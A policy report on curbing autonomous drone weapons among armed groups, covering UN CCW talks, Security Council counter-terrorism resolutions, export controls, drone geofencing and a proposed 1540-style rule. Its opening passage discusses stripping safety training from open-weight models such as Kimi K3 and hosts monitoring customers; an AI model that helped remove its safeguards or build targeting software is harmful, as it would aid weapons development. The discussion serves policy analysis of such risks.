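Filters can also block legitimate users. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* reports that when the AI platform Hugging Face was hacked, its security team tried to use the strongest commercial models to analyse the records of the attack. The requests were blocked because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the team used an open-weight Chinese model on its own machines instead. Filters for drone software would have the same problem, since the code that follows a vehicle for a film crew or a rescue team has much in common with the code that follows it for an attack. Open-weight models also let hospitals, small countries and researchers run AI under their own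 control, and Hadley stresses that he is not arguing against them.

His proposals are narrower. He wants developers to try to strip the safety training from their own models before release and publish the results, and he wants companies that host models for others to check customers who run stripped versions on a large scale. The second idea is promising because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and is far too large for a home computer. Most people who want to use it have to go through a hosting company, which can monitor its customers much as Anthropic does. But Hadley calls size "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because a host in a tolerant country could offer a stripped model to anyone with an account.

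Governments require little of this. The American government's testing agreements with the main AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not drone software. Hosts could also do nothing about a model small enough to run on the weapon itself, and the Russian team planned to put such a model on its drones.

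## What the United Nations talks and counter-terrorism rules say about non-state actors

Anthropic could ban the Russian team's accounts, but no international rule made the team's project a crime. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and the Security Council has separately told states to keep weapons, including drones, away from terrorists. Nearly all of these rules bind states, so they affect an armed group or a company only if a government writes them into national law and enforces it.

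### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has 128 parties. Its five protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, leftover explosives and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal expert meetings on these systems took place from 2014 to 2016, and a Group of Governmental Experts has met yearly since. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

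In principle, a new protocol could bind armed groups as well as governments. States amended the convention in 2001 so that in a civil war "each party to the conflict" must obey it. The amendment applies only on the territory of states that have accepted it, and a new protocol may set a different scope. Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso have joined the convention. Libya, Haiti, Myanmar and Yemen have not, so a protocol would not govern the fighting there unless they joined.

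The only text from these talks that mentions terrorists directly is one of eleven non-binding guiding principles that the convention's members endorsed in 2019. Under this principle, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, protection against hacking, and "the risk of acquisition by terrorist groups and the risk of proliferation". This is advice to defence ministries about their own purchases, and it does not cover a company that sells such a weapon or a programmer who writes the software for one at home. It only advises ministries to consider the risk, so they can follow it and still buy the weapon.

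The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), went further in two places. Under one paragraph, states shall refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures. Under another, states must take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations by persons, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. The second paragraph would matter more for a private military company, whose home state would have to act against it, than for a freelance developer, because writing targeting software does not in itself violate the laws of war.

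On 3 September 2026 the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, deleted a paragraph that was almost certainly the one on making and transferring weapons. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting, records his reasons. Some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia, which lost a war in 2020 partly because of Azerbaijan's drones, said it would have welcomed text on the transfer of these technologies and the risk of diversion.

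The experts adopted their report by consensus the next day. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report left out some of the progress states had made, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

The deletion mattered less than it might seem, because the paragraph covered only weapons that can never be used lawfully. An army can lawfully use an autonomous munition against tanks in an empty desert, so the paragraph would not have stopped a state from giving that munition to a militia. Two older protocols of the same convention are stricter. The 1996 version of the mines protocol forbids states to transfer any mine to anyone except another state or an authorised state agency, and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids transfers to "any State or non-State entity". A sentence copied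 from the mines protocol would bar sales of autonomous weapons to rebels, and probably to companies such as Vectus, even if armies could still buy them.

The experts also settled what counts as an autonomous weapon for the purpose of the talks. In a second United Nations transcript, the chair explains that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A weapon counts as autonomous if the people planning the attack give it only a category of target and it decides which objects in that category to strike, but not if they have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation.

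This description draws the line in a sensible place for the actors in Libya, Haiti and the Sahel. It excludes piloted FPV drones and terminal guidance onto a vehicle that someone has marked. It would include the Russian team's swarm, which was to look for anything its software labelled "enemy". It also helps investigators. The UN panel on Libya could not show how anyone had used the Kargu-2, but it would need to show only that the drone had a mode for finding its own targets, and STM's advertising would be evidence of that.

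Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, then stated for the record that the text creates no new legal obligations, that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code. Without code or flight data, a future panel would have to judge a weapon's capability mostly from brochures and wreckage.

### The November 2026 review conference and the General Assembly

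The UN Secretary-General called in 2023 for a binding instrument by 2026. In the week after the experts finished, states set out their positions for the November review conference, according to the UN transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction. The United States praised the report and asked for more time and more meetings.

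*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night of the conference almost hour by hour. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday evening the text referred to a "framework protocol", and later to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the proposal was to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

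The experts therefore have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a treaty mandate. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to Russian opposition. The Swiss have a point, since the earlier mandate asked only for elements of an instrument. But the drafters will have to start over on transfer and diversion, under the same consensus rule.

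The General Assembly votes by majority and has passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by wide margins. In December 2023, 152 states supported the first, which listed the weapons' spread to non-state actors among its concerns. Support rose to 166 the next year and has stayed at about that level, with 163 in autumn 2026 according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and against the 2025 one. The resolutions are not binding. A better measure of support for a treaty is Stop Killer Robots' count, reported by JURIST, of 98 states that favour a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

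Løvold thinks states that want rules must now pursue them outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans did. South Africa and India have warned against splitting the subject between forums. A willing majority could quickly agree on a separate treaty with a transfer ban and criminal penalties, but it would almost certainly lack Russia, and probably Turkey and the United States too. It could do little about a freelance team in Russia, though it could do a good deal about a dealer in Vienna.

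### Drones in the rules against terrorism

UN Security Council Resolution 1373 requires all states to deny terrorists any support, including by "eliminating the supply of weapons to terrorists". The Council adopted it 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council bind all UN members. The resolution does not distinguish between kinds of weapon, so it already covers drones that pick their own targets as well as rifles.

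The Security Council addressed drones by name in resolution 2370 of August 2017, a few weeks after the battle of Mosul. It condemned the flow of weapons, drones and drone components to the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other armed groups, and encouraged governments to break up the networks that buy them. Much of the resolution only urges states to act. The duty to cut off supply still comes from resolution 1373 and from the sanctions on the Islamic State and al-Qaeda, which also forbid training them.

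In October 2022 the Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee met in Mumbai and New Delhi and adopted the Delhi Declaration on terrorists' use of new technology. In it, the committee expressed concern about drones and promised non-binding principles, which followed in December 2023 as the Abu Dhabi Guiding Principles. They advise governments to assess the threat, regulate drones, work with manufacturers, and train investigators to recover evidence from captured aircraft. The United Arab Emirates chaired the committee that year, although the UN panel on Libya had found it supplying armed drones to Haftar in breach of an embargo. The committee's next principles, in January 2025, covered new ways of paying, which matters for front companies that buy parts online. Nobody has published an assessment of whether any government changed its laws because of the drone principles.

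The weakness of these rules is that the Council has never made states agree on who is a terrorist. It lists the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their affiliates, so JNIM and ISWAP are clear cases. For other groups, each government decides. Mali calls the FLA separatists terrorists, but the Council has not listed them. Myanmar's army declared the shadow government and the People's Defence Forces terrorist organisations three months after its coup. If neighbouring states accepted that label and strictly applied the ban on arming terrorists, they would favour the army, which bombs villages from the air.

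Counter-terrorism rules mostly do not cover private military companies. In Haiti, the gangs are closer to being covered than Vectus, which works for the Haitian government. The United States designated the Viv Ansanm coalition and the Gran Grif gang as terrorist organisations in May 2025. The relevant texts for companies are still the Montreux Document and the draft UN instrument on private military companies.

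### Export controls and limits built into drones

Export control depends on the goods and their destination, so it can work without a decision on who is a terrorist. Forty-two states, including the United States and Russia but not China, coordinate their lists of arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its list covers drones that can fly for a long time beyond the pilot's sight, which usually excludes ordinary camera quadcopters. The list also exempts software in the public domain, such as the free autopilots that volunteers maintain. The 35-member Missile Technology Control Regime covers longer-range systems like those the Houthis fire. Iran belongs to neither group. Both leave licensing and punishment to each member government.

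The United States nearly controlled AI models in a similar way. In January 2025 it announced a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. Weights are the numbers that make a model work. The rule exempted published weights, and the government dropped it that May.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers factory-made armed drones and requires its parties to act against diversion. But much of the trade runs through brokers, who arrange sales without touching the goods. The report of an Arms Trade Treaty (2026) working group describes how widely national laws on brokers differ. Some states control only brokering on their territory, while others also control their citizens' brokering abroad, and dealers use shell companies to exploit the gaps. Project Opus depended on such gaps, using Emirati companies, South African helicopters and freight papers that named Jordan.

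Governments can also control goods that appear on no list. Under catch-all rules, exporters need a licence for anything they know, or have been told, is for a forbidden military use, which in the EU covers military use in countries under an arms embargo. Police can act on such rules. In July 2024 Spain and Germany arrested four men whom they accused of buying parts for Hezbollah drones, enough for several hundred aircraft according to the Spanish investigators. The case also suggests that a small network can buy many parts before anyone notices, since each order on its own would look like one from a model-aircraft club.

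There is limited evidence that such controls have an effect. China's tighter policing of the Myanmar border probably helped make rebel drones more expensive. Western controls on Russia, the most ambitious of recent years, have made electronics more expensive and slower to arrive, but Ukrainian investigators still find Western chips in Russian drones. The same price rise would hurt a rebel group more because it has far less money than Russia, but it also needs far fewer parts.

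Drone manufacturers can build restrictions into their aircraft. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the civilian market, long used geofencing, software that stops a drone from taking off or flying in listed areas such as airports. In early 2017 it added much of Iraq and Syria to the list. Islamic State drone attacks fell that year, but the coalition was also jamming the drones, bombing the workshops and retaking Mosul, so nobody can say how much DJI's change contributed. In April 2022 the company stopped selling in Russia and Ukraine, but both armies kept flying its drones, which volunteers and traders bought elsewhere.

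DJI has since replaced most of the hard limits with warnings that the pilot can dismiss, in much of Europe in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025, arguing that pilots should carry the responsibility. Hard limits annoyed firefighters and surveyors with good reasons to fly near airports, and they never applied to FPV drones assembled in workshops, which have no single maker. The maker's sales data remains useful because it could show a dealer near a war zone ordering far more aircraft than the local farmers need.

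### Resolution 1540 and a copy for autonomous weapons

The Security Council has gone much further on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004, soon after the exposure of a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Many states had no law against what the network's middlemen had done.

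Resolution 1540, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, imposes three duties on every state. A state may not support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. It must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use them, and must also punish attempts, complicity and financing. It must account for related materials, protect them physically, and control its borders and exports.

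The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". It already covers drones specially designed to deliver one of the three kinds of weapon.

A committee of the Council, whose mandate runs until 2032, follows up with reports, advice and offers of help, but it cannot punish anyone. Nearly all states have reported to it at least once, but many still have gaps in their laws, mostly in biological security and export control.

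One proposal is for the Council to adopt a resolution like 1540 for autonomous weapons. Part of the model would transfer well, because it binds states that would never sign a treaty and covers individuals, companies and rebels without anyone having to call them terrorists. It also extends to attempts and financing, so it would apply to a developer before the weapon was first flown. In 2023 a British court sentenced the doctoral student who built a drone for the Islamic State to life in prison, but prosecutors had to prove that he was preparing terrorism. A law on the 1540 model would make it an offence to build an autonomous weapon without a state's authority, whatever the builder intended.

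A Security Council resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 might be easier to agree on than a treaty. Resolution 1540 left the arsenals of the Council's permanent members alone, and Russia and the United States might accept a similar rule that disarmed only non-state actors. Several governments objected in 2004 to fifteen states making law for the whole world, and they would object more strongly if the Council regulated private autonomous weapons while its own members fielded theirs.

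Resolution 1540 defines non-state actors as those acting without the lawful authority of any state. A rule that copied this definition would not cover Vectus, which acts for Haiti's government. The Russian team said it had state money, and Moscow could give it lawful authority at any time. The rule would therefore apply mainly to rebels and independent developers, and leave companies that work for governments to other rules.

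The deeper difficulty is that resolution 1540 relied on earlier treaties, which had already banned biological and chemical weapons and restricted nuclear ones. The treaties' annexes and the suppliers' lists identified the materials to watch. Enriched uranium is not sold to the public, and inspectors can weigh it. No such treaty covers autonomous weapons. Their physical parts are cameras, motors, batteries and small computers, which a state cannot restrict without closing its electronics trade. Their distinguishing part is software, which a thief can copy without removing the original, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft.

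Resolution 1540 has failed to stop an armed group from using common materials for chemical weapons. The Islamic State attacked with chlorine, which is widely used in waterworks, and made its own sulphur mustard, more than ten years after the resolution obliged Iraq and Syria to prevent this. Neither government controlled the territory where it happened. The same problem would arise with autonomous weapons in northern Mali and north-western Yemen.

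A narrower copy is more plausible. The Council could require states to license finished autonomous munitions and the modules that select targets, to record who holds them, and to make unauthorised supply a crime. Few companies make these products, and nearly all of them sell to governments. Military explosives and detonators are much easier to control than cameras, and most states already license them. These rules would not stop a team that writes its own targeting software, but the team would still need explosives or another weapon to put on the drone.

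### Whether a ban would help against non-state actors

Sceptics argue that agreements between states will not stop determined non-state actors, who can adapt commercial robots and published software. They usually cite *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others, which instead considers other points of control, including manufacturers, distributors, software, explosive payloads and physical defences. Some sceptics add that a ban would restrict the states that obey it while the groups they fight carry on.

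Supporters of a ban answer that armed groups seldom invent weapons, and mostly get what states and companies have made in quantity. In a 2015 open letter, thousands of AI and robotics researchers warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap to mass-produce and certain to reach the black market. A ban would mean fewer factories and smaller stocks, and so fewer weapons to steal or sell. It would also make supplying them a crime, because treaties of this kind, including the mine ban and the chemical weapons treaty, usually require their members to pass criminal laws.

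The 1997 mine ban is the best available test, and both sides can cite it. More than 50 states once made anti-personnel mines, and about a dozen still reserve the right to. Member states have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the open trade has almost ended. Armed groups then made their own, and in several recent years improvised mines caused more recorded casualties than any other type. Even so, a group that must build each mine by hand lays fewer than one that can buy them in bulk. The ban is also fragile, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave it because they feared Russia.

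Comparing autonomous weapons to mines favors supporters of a ban. An improvised mine needs explosive and a trigger, and making a hundred takes roughly a hundred times the work of making one. Targeting software takes great effort to write but almost none to copy. If a capable program were leaked or published, a ban on production would quickly become much less useful.

Events so far still slightly favour the supporters. The weapons closest to autonomy in the hands of armed groups, or on battlefields full of militias, are the Kargu-2 and the Harpy in Libya and the Houthis' 358 missile. All three are factory products of a state's arms industry. The home-made weapon attempted in Russia never flew, as far as anyone knows, and Myanmar's workshops never tried to build one. Armed groups can also capture weapons from states. The separatist FLA held an intact Bayraktar control station in Kidal for a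 time, and could have taken autonomous munitions too if the Malian army had kept them there.

But the suppliers in those cases are also the states least likely to accept a ban. Turkey has said it does not want a binding instrument, and Iran is not a party to the CCW. Israel, where the Harpy was made, voted against the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, as did Russia and the United States. Iran has ignored the embargo on the Houthis for eleven years, and another prohibition would be unlikely to change its behavior. A ban would help by restraining producers who obey the law, in countries such as Ukraine's European partners, which are only now beginning to make such weapons in quantity. Timing matters because each year adds to the stocks that would have to be collected under a later ban, and AI systems are getting better at writing the software. The experts in Geneva are not due to finish their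 draft before the end of 2028.
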